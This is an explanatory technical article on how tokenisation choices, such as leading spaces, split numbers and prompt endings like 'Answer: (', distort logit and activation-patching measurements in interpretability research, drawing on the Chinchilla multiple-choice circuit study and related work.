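# Tokenisation artefacts in mechanistic interpretability

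## Tokens, next-token probabilities and circuits

A large language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text that it handles as single units, each with its own number. A token may be a whole common word, part of a word, a letter or a punctuation mark. A fixed procedure, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens before the model runs, and the model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal components produce such outputs. Its experiments mostly measure chosen tokens at chosen positions. A tokenisation artefact is a result that reflects how the tokeniser cut the text rather than how the model handles the content. Multiple-choice questions are prone to such artefacts because an answer such as "D" has several near-identical tokens. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis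 Interpretability Scale?*, had to design their prompt to account for this when they studied the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

### How a tokeniser gets its vocabulary

The GPT and Llama models use byte-pair encoding, originally a data-compression algorithm. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to words because the translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle words outside them. The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until it reaches the number of merges the designer has set.

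Their toy example has four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", with a dot to mark the end of each word:

| Merge | low | lowest | newer | wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · |
| r + · | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| l + o | lo w · | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| lo + w | low · | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
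| e + r· | low · | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· |

Each merged pair occurs twice. Several pairs tie, and this order is one way of breaking the ties. To split a new word, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. "Lower", which is not among the four words, becomes "low" and "er·". This split follows from the counts alone, without any rule about stems or endings.

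Tens of thousands of merges join a frequent string into one symbol but leave a rare string in pieces. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 50,257 tokens: the 256 possible byte values, 50,000 tokens made by merges, and one end-of-text marker. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) measured the effect of rarity on recent tokenisers. For the 5,000 most common English words, the Claude and Gemini tokenisers averaged well above 0.75 words per token. For words drawn at random from a large English dictionary, they averaged between 0.35 and 0.45, or more than two tokens per word.

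### Spaces, digits and canonical tokenisation

Most tokenisers attach the space before a word to the word itself. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) describes how GPT-2 does this. Before any merging, a pattern splits the text into chunks, each holding a word, a run of digits or a run of punctuation, with at most one space in front. Merges never cross the edge of a chunk. The vocabulary therefore contains both " world", which occurs in running text, and "world", which is used where no space comes before the word. The two have different token IDs and different learned vectors, and the model has to learn from data that they mean nearly the same thing.

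Single letters also have separate tokens with and without a leading space. In Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about the form in which silicon most commonly occurs in nature. The options are "A. Metallic element", "B. Sulfide", "C. Fluoride" and "D. Oxide", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The "D" in "D. Oxide" starts a new line, so it is token 35. If the answer "D" follows "Answer:" with the usual space, it is token 423.

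Tokenisers differ in how they treat the character before a word, so an experimenter has to check each model separately. Llama 2's tokeniser adds a dummy space at the start of every text, so "world" alone gets the same token as "world" in "hello world". GPT-4's splitting pattern allows a word to include one preceding character other than a letter, a digit or a line break, so an opening bracket and the letter after it can merge into one token.

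The tokenisation of numbers varies more. GPT-2 has one token for 127 but needs two for 677 and two for 804, and a four-digit number may stay whole or split one-three, two-two or three-one, depending on which digits merged in training. Llama 2 splits every number into single digits. A space before a digit can also behave differently from a space before a letter. *Mind the Gap* notes that " 1" becomes a separate space followed by "1" in the same setting where " D" is one token. The differences between models are clearest in long words. Roberts and colleagues found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one tokeniser, six in GPT-5's and nine in the early Llama models'.

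For any one tokeniser, though, a string has exactly one canonical tokenisation, the sequence that the tokeniser returns. Other token sequences can spell the same string. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (Geng, Gambhir and colleagues, 2024) calls the canonical sequence the "proper tokenization" and gives the example of "aaaa" in GPT-2. The tokeniser returns the single token 24794, but "aaa" followed by "a", or "aa" followed by "aa", decodes to the same four letters. An experimenter can feed any of these sequences to the model.

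The order of the merges determines which token sequence is canonical. Suppose a tokeniser has learned the merges a+a, aa+a, a+b and b+b, in that order. It splits "aaabb" into "aaa" and "bb". Swapping the second and third merges gives "aa", "ab" and "b" instead. Tokenising two strings separately and joining the results may also not give the canonical tokenisation of the joined string. In GPT-3's tokeniser, "[" is token 58 and "]" is token 60, but "[]" is the single token 21737. Adding one character to the end of a prompt can therefore change the token before it.

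### From logits to probabilities

At the end of a prompt the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all tokens. For a token t with logit z(t),

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every token u.

For the silicon question, suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, with invented logits of 1 for " A", 2 for " B", 0 for " C" and 4 for " D". The exponentials are about 2.7, 7.4, 1 and 54.6, which add up to 65.7. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 4%, 11%, 2% and 83%.

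Adding 10 to all four logits would not change these percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A single logit therefore has no meaning on its own, but the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Here the logit for " D" is 2 higher than the logit for " B", so " D" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as " B", whatever the other logits are.

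Equal changes in a logit can also change the probability by different amounts. Raising the logit of " D" from 4 to 6 lifts its probability from 83% to 97%, while raising it from 0 to 2 would lift it from 8% to 40%. A component that always adds the same amount to the logit can therefore look weak or strong depending on the logit's starting value. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend against relying on probability alone.

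### Finding the components behind an answer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the learned vector for the token at that position (in GPT-2, plus one for the position itself). Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits. For the silicon question, the relevant logits come from the final position, the colon after "Answer".

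Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the final position computes a weight for each earlier position and adds a mixture of the information from those positions, in proportion to the weights. On the silicon prompt, a head might put most of its weight on the "D" of the fourth option and add a vector that raises the logit of " D". The other main kind of component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Chinchilla has 5,120.

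A circuit is the set of components, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John have gone to a shop and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". The researchers found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this prediction. The circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of an attention head and a token position.

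*Direct logit attribution* asks how much a component adds to a token's logit by itself, without help from later components. Since the final residual stream is a sum of outputs, the logits are a sum too, provided that the normalising factor stays fixed. Lieberum and colleagues compute the contribution of a component with output f(p) on prompt p as

Δ = W f(p) / RMS,

where W is the unembedding matrix and RMS, the normalising factor, is the root mean square of the final residual stream. Suppose that one head adds 0.1 to " A", 0.3 to " B", 0.2 to " C" and 1.8 to " D". The average, 0.6, raises all four options alike and does nothing to choose among them, so the head's net contribution to " D" is 1.2. An experimenter can also subtract the average over the whole vocabulary. That version picks up components that favour answer letters in general over other words, which the four-letter average misses.

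*Activation patching* measures a component's total effect, including its effect through later components. The experimenter needs two prompts that differ in the detail under study. The clean prompt could be the silicon question as it stands, and the corrupted prompt could be the same question with "Sulfide" and "Oxide" swapped, which moves the right answer from D to B. In Heimersheim and Nanda's description, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and replaces one value, such as the output of one head at the final position, with the saved value from the clean run. If the model's output moves back towards " D", that head carries information about which option is correct. Repeating this for all heads and positions maps where this information is.

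Patching clean values into a corrupted run shows which values are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into a clean run shows which ones the behaviour needs. If two heads are both necessary, restoring only one does not recover the behaviour, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either head is sufficient without the other, restoring one recovers the behaviour, and corrupting only one leaves it intact.

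Both methods usually use the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of an incorrect one. In the silicon example, it is 4 − 2 = 2 on the clean prompt. If it is −2 on the corrupted prompt and patching a head raises it to 1, the patch has restored three quarters of the gap. The measure also suits attribution, because a component's contribution to it is the component's contribution to " D" minus its contribution to " B", so a component that raises both logits equally contributes zero.

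Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can rise either because the correct answer's logit rose or because the incorrect answer's logit fell. A patch that merely damages the model may lower the incorrect answer's logit, so they advise checking each logit separately. They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. The choice of metric affects where an effect appears to be located. In the factual-recall experiments of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of the subject's name appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference, with the same model and the same patches.

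*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used a variant for questions with four options, comparing the change in the correct option's logit with the average change over all four. The methods have otherwise changed little, and *For What Reason?* (2026) still applied patching and logit attribution to the difference between two answer words, "able" and "unable".

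### Tokens as the unit of measurement

Every method above takes a token, a position or both as its unit, but researchers usually ask about an answer, a word or a letter. The early circuit studies avoided this mismatch through their choice of task. Wang and colleagues filled their sentences with names, places and objects that are single tokens in GPT-2. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task partly because "the right answer is a single token, so success is easy to score".

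The logit difference between two names covers only part of the model's output. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences that Wang and colleagues tested, but the correct name's average probability was only 49%, so much of the rest went to tokens outside the comparison. That may not matter for a question about names. On the silicon prompt, however, some of the probability outside the four leading-space tokens may be on token 35, "D" without a space, which is the same answer as token 423, "D" with a leading space. An experimenter who records only token 423 would not count that probability towards D.

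The mismatch also affects inputs. Swapping "Sulfide" and "Oxide" changes a single fact about the prompt only if the two words take the same number of tokens. Otherwise, everything between them shifts by at least one position, and a patch at a fixed position inserts the value from one word into the place of another. Questions about a letter inside a word are even harder to pose in tokens, because the letter has no position of its own to patch when the whole word is one token.

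## How one answer spreads over several tokens, and how to measure it

In the silicon question, a model can split its probability for answer D between "D" and " D". Lieberum and colleagues list "X", " X", " X." and " X," as tokens over which Chinchilla might spread its prediction of a letter X. Measuring only one of these is safe if the others have almost no probability, or if they make up the same share of each answer's total probability.

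### The share on the measured token

Call the tokens that express answer a at a given position its variant tokens. The probability of the answer is the sum over them:

P(a) = Σ p(v), with the sum running over every variant token v of a.

An experiment usually measures one of these tokens, m_a. The share of the answer that falls on it is

s_a = p(m_a) / P(a).

The measured token therefore has probability s_a × P(a), and its logarithm is log P(a) + log s_a. Subtracting the same expression for a second answer b gives

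log p(m_a) − log p(m_b) = log P(a) − log P(b) + log s_a − log s_b.

The left-hand side equals the measured logit difference, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, derives. On the right, log P(a) − log P(b) is the quantity the experimenter wants, and log s_a − log s_b is the error introduced by spreading an answer over several tokens. The error is zero only when the two shares are equal.

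A constructed example shows how large the error can be. The remaining 0.20 of the probability is on tokens that express neither answer.

| Answer | Leading-space token | Bare token | Sum, P(a) | Share on the leading-space token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

On the leading-space tokens, the logit difference is ln(0.20/0.27) = −0.30, so B leads. On the summed probabilities, it is ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.51, so A leads. The first value is lower than the second by 0.81 because of the share term, ln 0.40 − ln 0.90 = −0.81. The bare tokens give ln(0.30/0.03) = 2.30 in favour of A. If the share were 0.40 for both answers, " B" would have a probability of 0.12 and the leading-space tokens would give the right value, ln(0.20/0.12) = 0.51.

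Patching makes this worse, because a patch can change each token's share of the answer's probability. Suppose that patching one head moves 0.20 of probability from "A" to " A" and changes no other token. P(A) is still 0.50, but the logit difference on the leading-space tokens rises from −0.30 to ln(0.40/0.27) = 0.39. The head appears to switch the answer from B to A, although it only affects whether a space comes before the letter.

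A real effect can also go unnoticed. Suppose a patch raises only the logit of "A", increasing its probability from 0.30 to 0.45. The probabilities of all other tokens shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of " A" to " B" does not change and the measured difference stays at −0.30. The summed difference, however, grows from 0.51 to 0.95.

Summing the variants corrects both errors, but it does not separate spacing from content. In the table, B is more probable than A among the leading-space tokens, and A is ten times as probable as B among the bare ones. A component that multiplied the odds of both leading-space tokens by ten relative to all other tokens would turn A's summed lead of 0.51 into a lead of 0.17 for B. The model's answer really would change, even though the component carries no information about which option is correct. Choosing a prompt ending that determines whether the answer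 starts with a space removes this ambiguity.

Some researchers use the probability of the most likely variant instead of the sum. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies models trained to read concepts from another model's internal values, found that Qwen3-8B has separate token IDs for variants such as "leaf" and " leaf", and used the larger of the two probabilities. Applied to the table, this gives ln(0.30/0.27) = 0.11 in favour of A, which has the right sign but is too small. With two variants per answer, the larger probability is at least half of the sum, so the error in the difference cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, whereas the error from using a fixed token for each answer has no such limit.

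### Several answers on one first token

The opposite problem arises when different answers begin with the same token. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so 12 and 17 both begin with "1". Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 0.20, 17 a probability of 0.25 and 40 a probability of 0.35. The first token "1" then has a probability of 0.45 and "4" has 0.35. Comparing 17 with 40 by their first tokens would put 17 ahead by ln(0.45/0.35) = 0.25, when it is actually behind by ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34. The equation for the share still holds, but s for the answer 17 is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8. A value above 1 means that the measured token's probability includes that of other answers.

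Patching has the same problem. If a patch raises the logit of "1", the experimenter cannot tell whether it made 12 or 17 more likely.

Word labels have a similar problem, even when no two share a first token. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used the labels "SUPPORTS" and "REFUTES" with Llama-family models. The tokeniser splits "SUPPORTS" into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and "REFUTES" into "REF" and "UTES". Many other words could begin with "S", so the probability on that token may not belong to "SUPPORTS". In rare cases, the most likely first token belonged to one label, but the other label was more likely as a whole. The study therefore computed the probability of each whole label and kept the first-token values only as a check.

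*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) found that scoring only the first token is an approximation that works well in practice when no two labels start with the same token, and used a different approximation when they do. That condition doesn't rule out overlap with text outside the label set. For example, after "Answer:", the token " A" might be the answer label or the article at the start of a sentence such as "A compound with oxygen". " B" has no such second use, which is one reason not to assume that the shares for A and B are equal.

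A *stop factor* separates an answer from longer answers that begin in the same way. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured how language models choose when a prompt asks for a random integer. Without a correction, the probability of writing "1" includes every case in which the model goes on to write "17". Ansari therefore multiplied the probability of each number by the probability that the model stops straight after it:

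P(n) = Σ [p(v) × p(stop after v)], with the sum running over the spellings v of n.

Ansari counted each number's spelling with and without a leading space, and treated an end-of-text marker, an end-of-turn marker, a newline or a double newline as the end of the answer. The choice of stop tokens matters because a chat model may write a number and a newline and then continue, which Ansari counts as a complete answer. Ansari also left out non-canonical spellings, such as "1" followed by "7" where the tokeniser has a single token for 17. The result is a lower bound on the model's full probability of writing each number.

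For answer letters, the stop condition must accept a full stop after the letter as well as an end marker, because a model that writes "D. Oxide" has answered D. To avoid counting the same text twice, the experimenter should add " D." to the sum as a separate variant only if the tokeniser has a single token for it. If the tokeniser splits it into " D" and ".", the probability of " D" already includes it.

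### Surface form competition

Researchers who evaluate language models met the same problem with whole phrases. They often scored multiple-choice questions by computing the probability of each option's text after the question and picking the highest. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that an option also competes with every other way of saying the same thing. In their example, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The model can give much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, which leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", already a rare phrase. When they asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

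Their correction divides the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels. They call the logarithm of this ratio domain conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). They tried it on 16 test sets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Depending on the model, it had the best or joint best score on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered accuracy on ARC Easy, another set of school science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

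It is less clear that competition between phrasings explains the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on questions about causes and effects by reversing each question, so that the model scored the same continuation after two different beginnings and phrasings could not compete. Their results only partly support their conclusion that competition was the main reason raw probability had done worse than PMI. Raw probability did better on the reversed questions for four of the eight model sizes, equally well for one and worse for three. For the largest model, its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI had reached 89.2% on the original questions.

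Accuracy can rise for other reasons, so Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, used a more direct measure, the total probability of all the listed options. Any probability that the model gives to synonyms of the options must be in the remainder, provided that no option is the beginning of another. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, synonyms cannot have changed the model's choice. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35 and the remainder is 0.10, "puddle" would reach only 0.45 even if the whole remainder belonged to its synonyms.

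In the constructed example, the leading-space tokens hold 0.47 of the probability. The remaining 0.53 far exceeds the 0.07 gap between A and B, so these tokens fail the test. The summed variants hold 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 equals the gap between A and B after summing, so unlisted forms of B could at most produce a tie.

The test establishes only the ranking of the answers. Circuit studies also depend on the size of the logit difference, which a small remainder can change considerably. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the measured difference is 0.45. If the remaining 0.10 all belonged to "puddle", the true difference would be 0.20, and if it all belonged to "whirlpool bath", it would be 0.62.

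Wiegreffe and colleagues then tried to shrink the remainder by changing the prompt. They tested six models on three sets of questions, showing each question alone, with a plain list of options, or with lettered options. With lettered options and one worked example, all six models put nearly 100% of their probability on the listed answers. This did not always make them more accurate. For GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, two models without instruction tuning, the rank correlation between probability on the options and accuracy was −0.84 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects. The correlation was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, which both had further training.

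They also measured the effects of the options and the question separately. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised the total probability on them from 0% to 67% on average, but accuracy stayed close to chance. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and the total probability by only 3. A high total therefore shows that the model is answering in the expected form, but is weak evidence that it knows the answer. The strongest models did best with the options in the prompt, and PMI scoring generally lowered their accuracy.

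Later work has not settled on one method. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) scored the same questions both by letter and by option text, using PMI as one of three text scores. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) used no such correction and relied instead on consistent formatting, leading spaces and several response formats.

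The choice of token also matters when the options are lettered. In *Mind the Gap*, Qwen 2.5 72B came first of 15 models on MMLU when the measured token included the space before the letter, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first when that space was part of the prompt. The two setups differ in the prompt as well as the measured token, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of an answer being spread over several tokens.

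The total can vary widely in a freer task. The instruction-tuned models that Ansari kept in the analysis gave a valid number between 1 and 30 and then stopped with a probability ranging from 0.21 to almost 1.00. In some excluded cases, the probability was 0.002 or lower. Instruction tuning alone therefore does not guarantee that the probability is on the expected answers.

### Inspecting a prompt before measuring it

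The shares depend on the model, the tokeniser and the last few characters of the prompt, so an experimenter has to check them on the experiment's own prompts. TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and editing a model's internal values, has functions for most of the steps. In version 3.0, the recommended way to load a model is through the `TransformerBridge` class, for example with `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")`. Unless noted otherwise, the functions below are methods of that class, documented in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*.

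1. Print every token of the prompt with its ID. `to_tokens` returns the IDs and `to_str_tokens` returns the matching strings. The strings have to show spaces, because "D" and " D" are otherwise easy to confuse. In the silicon prompt, the last token should be the colon and the four option letters should be bare tokens.

2. Confirm that each answer is one token in its actual context. `to_single_token(" D")` returns the ID, or raises an error if the string takes more than one token. This checks the string only in isolation, so tokenise the prompt with the answer attached as well, and compare the result with the tokens of the prompt alone. The longer sequence should be the same sequence plus one token. If an earlier token has changed, the model is not receiving the text in its canonical tokenisation.

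3. Check the start-of-text token, a special marker that many models expect at the first position. TransformerLens adds one by default whenever it tokenises a string, even for models trained without it, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting place. It does the same for a fragment of a prompt, which shifts every position in the fragment by one, so pass `prepend_bos=False` for fragments. The `generate` function accepts this setting but does not apply it, and follows the tokeniser's own default instead. Generated text and measured logits can therefore come from different inputs. Passing the same token IDs to both avoids the mismatch.

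4. For a chat model, inspect the prompt after applying the chat template, which is the fixed text and markers around each message. The template may already contain a start-of-text token, so make sure that there is only one. Also check what the model writes first in its turn. With the default template, Qwen3-0.6B opened a reasoning block with a probability of 0.99965 in Ansari's test, which left about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all the valid numbers together. A logit difference between two numbers at that position would compare two outputs that the model practically never produces there. Ansari closed the reasoning block in the template before measuring.

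5. List the 20 likeliest next tokens. This shows forms of the answer that the experimenter had not thought of, such as a letter after an opening bracket, and openings such as "The". The function `test_prompt`, documented in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utils module*, prints the rank, logit and probability of an answer along with the top tokens. It lists 10 tokens by default, so set `top_k=20`. It also puts a space in front of the answer unless `prepend_space_to_answer` is false, so a test of "D" is really a test of " D". Ranks start at zero. In the documentation's example, the prompt is "Why did the elephant cross the", and " road" has rank 2, which is third place, with a probability of 3.51%. The `utils` module is deprecated and the current example takes the function from `utilities`.

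6. Sum the variants. `test_prompt` prints its results without returning them, so take the logits at the final position from the model itself, apply softmax over the whole vocabulary and add up the probabilities of each answer's variant tokens. Softmax over the four answer letters alone always adds up to 1 and would hide any probability on other tokens. The list of 20 is for finding variants, and a sum should not stop there. *Oops, Wait* (2026), a study of words such as "wait" in the output of reasoning models, merged forms that differ in capitals or a leading space but stored only the top 20 logits at each step. Any form below that cut-off is missing from the total.

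7. Report the share captured. This takes two kinds of number: the share s_a for each answer, and the total probability that the measured tokens hold together. In the constructed example, the shares are 0.40 for A and 0.90 for B, and the leading-space tokens hold 0.47 in total. Give the figures separately for clean, corrupted and patched runs, since an average over all of them can hide a change in the shares.

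There is no standard threshold for the total. Ansari discarded results where the valid numbers had a total probability below 0.0001, because the ratio of two near-zero quantities is numerically meaningless, and required at least 0.10 for the main analyses. A low total means that the model is mostly doing something other than answering, which no choice of variant tokens can correct. If the total is high but the shares are unequal, the model is answering, but the measured tokens misrepresent its answer. Ansari notes that scoring only one spelling gives a plausible number and that "nothing in the output flags the error".

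## Ending the prompt so that the answer is one token

Summing the variant tokens corrects for a model spreading its answer across them, but an experimenter can also prevent most of the spread by choosing the last few characters of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues ended every Chinchilla prompt with "Answer: (". After an opening bracket, the next token is very likely to be a letter without a space.

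### The Chinchilla experiment

Earlier circuit studies had mostly used small models such as GPT-2 small, and Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know whether the same methods would work on a model as large as Chinchilla. They chose multiple-choice answering because smaller models can't do it. On MMLU with five worked examples, Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter for 68% of the questions, while the 7B and 1B models of the same family managed 26% and 25%, about what guessing would give. The 7B model reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of each option instead of its letter, so it seems to have some of the knowledge but not the ability to turn it into a letter. The study examines how the 70B model gets from the right option to the right letter.

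The researchers took questions from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well, because they expected the circuit to be easier to find there. Each prompt opened with a sentence about a knowledgeable AI that answers multiple-choice questions, then gave the question and four options labelled "(A)" to "(D)", and ended with "Answer: (". The prompts for the circuit analysis contained no worked examples. Chinchilla's tokeniser keeps each option letter separate from its brackets.

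Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) made up 80% of the total positive direct logit attribution to the correct letter, measured relative to the four-letter average and averaged over 128 prompts. Patching the outputs of all 45 at once from one question into another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question.

The researchers had no satisfying explanation for two of the results for single components. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect on prompts where B was correct.

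The attribution counts only the four bare letters, "A" to "D". A head that raised " D", with a leading space, but not "D" would contribute nothing, so the method depends on the model answering with a bare letter.

### What the open bracket changes

Suppose the silicon question labels its options "(A)" to "(D)" but the prompt ends with "Answer:". An answer in the same style would be " (D)", which typically starts with a single token for the space and bracket, " (". All four options share that token, so the logits at the colon show at most whether the model is about to open a bracket. Ending the prompt with "Answer: (" moves the measurement to the position where the four answers differ.

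The bracket also makes most of the variants unlikely. Writers seldom put a space after an opening bracket, so the model is unlikely to predict tokens that begin with a space, such as " D", " D." and " D,". The first of these would produce "( D". The option list strengthens the effect with four examples of a letter enclosed in brackets. The other tokens are still possible, since softmax gives every token some probability.

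The bare letter now holds nearly all of each answer's probability, so the shares s_a and s_b are both close to 1 and the error term log s_a − log s_b is close to zero. With shares of 0.99 for A and 0.97 for B, for example, the error would be 0.02, compared with 0.81 in the constructed example of the previous section.

Lieberum and colleagues report no comparison with other endings, so the size of the improvement in Chinchilla is unknown. Results on a synthetic version of their task indirectly suggest that the answer letters held nearly all the probability. In this version, the model only has to pick the option that is the same as a given token, which takes no factual knowledge. The 1B and 7B models could not pick the right letter, but their average loss (the negative logarithm of the correct letter's probability) was ln 4 = 1.39, the same as for a uniform guess among the four letters. If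 the four letters had held only half of the probability, at 1/8 each, the loss would have been ln 8 = 2.08.

The stated purpose of the ending was to "force the model to focus on the token 'X'". Here "focus" refers to the model's prediction, which is spread over the tokens in its vocabulary, and not to the weights of its attention heads, which are spread over earlier positions in the prompt. The bracket concentrates the prediction on one token. It cannot affect anything at the option labels, because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones. It does change the final position, from which the heads attend to the labels, so their attention to the correct label could become stronger or weaker, and the concentrated prediction doesn't show which.

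### How the correct letter heads copy a label

An attention head uses three kinds of vector. It computes a *query* at the current position, and a *key* and a *value* at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position, and the value is the information it moves. Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads roughly into four groups by where they attend from the final position:

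- *Correct letter heads* attend to the label of the correct option.
- *Uniform heads* attend about equally to all four labels.
- *Single letter heads* mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever option is correct.
- *Amplification heads* attend to the last few tokens, and may strengthen information that is already there.

The head with the largest direct effect, head 62 in layer 40, is a correct letter head. Applied to the silicon question, the proposed mechanism works as follows:

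1. Heads that the researchers call *content gatherers* attend from the final bracket to the last token of "Oxide" and bring information about that option to the final position.
2. The correct letter heads use this information to form a query that matches the key at the "D" label.
3. The value at that label carries the identity of the token "D", which MLPs in the early and middle layers have strengthened there.
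4. The heads add this information to the final position, which raises the logit of "D".

Some of the connections are hypotheses, but there is evidence for the main ones. Head 18 in layer 24, the most prominent content gatherer, has a small direct effect and a large total effect. Replacing its output changed the attention of the correct letter heads, which explains the difference. Three dimensions describe the variation in the queries and keys well enough that performance on these questions does not drop. In head 62, the keys for the four labels form four clusters arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point towards the matching clusters but are more scattered, possibly because of the model's uncertainty about which option is correct.

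These heads attend to the label and not to the option's text, even though the label "D" comes before "Oxide" and its position therefore cannot contain any information about that word. The most likely explanation is that other heads have already identified the right option, and the correct letter heads only look up its label. The researchers mention another possibility, which is that a label's position can record whether one of the *earlier* options was correct, and a head could infer the answer from that.

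The open bracket matters in the last step because it makes the measured answer token "D", the same token that the heads attend to in the option list. A head can therefore raise the right logit by copying what it attends to. If the options were written "D. Oxide" and the prompt ended in "Answer:", the head would attend to "D" but the model would have to produce " D", so some component would have to convert one into the other. If a later MLP did this, direct logit attribution on " D" would credit the MLP and make the head look unimportant.

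The conversion may be easy, because the two tokens have related learned vectors. In Llama 3.1, *Mind the Gap* measured the cosine similarity of these vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A bare letter had a similarity of about 0.6 to the same letter with a leading space, and about 0.2 to a different letter with a leading space. Two different bare letters had a similarity of about 0.3. The difference in similarity between the right answer and a wrong one is therefore larger when the tokens match (1.0 against 0.3) than when they don't (0.6 against 0.2), at least in the vectors the model starts from.

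### Partial tokens and the trailing space

Another way to get a bare letter is to end the prompt with "Answer: ", including the space. The next token should then be "D", which matches the "D" in "D. Oxide". But the model would normally use the space and the letter together as the single token " D", so this prompt ends with a partial token.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, studied how much partial tokens distort a model's predictions. The problem can arise whenever the prompt's tokens followed by the continuation's tokens are not the canonical tokenisation of the whole text. For example, when Llama 3.2 1B is given the prompt " natural language processin", it assigns the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. In ordinary text, " processing" is always one token, but the prompt ends with " process" followed by "in", a sequence that the tokeniser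 never produces before a "g". The model has learned how the tokeniser splits text, so these two tokens are strong evidence that the word is *not* "processing". The canonical token sequence for " natural language processing" is about 30 million times as probable as the sequence that the prompt forces.

To measure the effect on realistic prompts, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a given sentence or piece of code and supplied the beginning of the repetition. One version of the prompt stopped at the end of a word or punctuation mark, partway through a token. The comparison version stopped just before that token. The German word "Eigelb" (egg yolk), for instance, consists of "Ei" and "gelb", but the tokeniser splits it into " E", "igel" and "b". A prompt that stops after "Ei" therefore ends partway through "igel".

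| Model and text | Accuracy, stopping inside a token | Accuracy, stopping where the token begins | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Chinese | 15.4% | 93.9% | −7.49 |
| Qwen3-32B, German | 16.4% | 89.5% | −6.61 |
| Qwen3-32B, code | 5.1% | 88.5% | −7.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 27.1% | 88.4% | −4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 5.2% | 99.2% | −6.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B, code | 4.0% | 99.6% | −2.26 |

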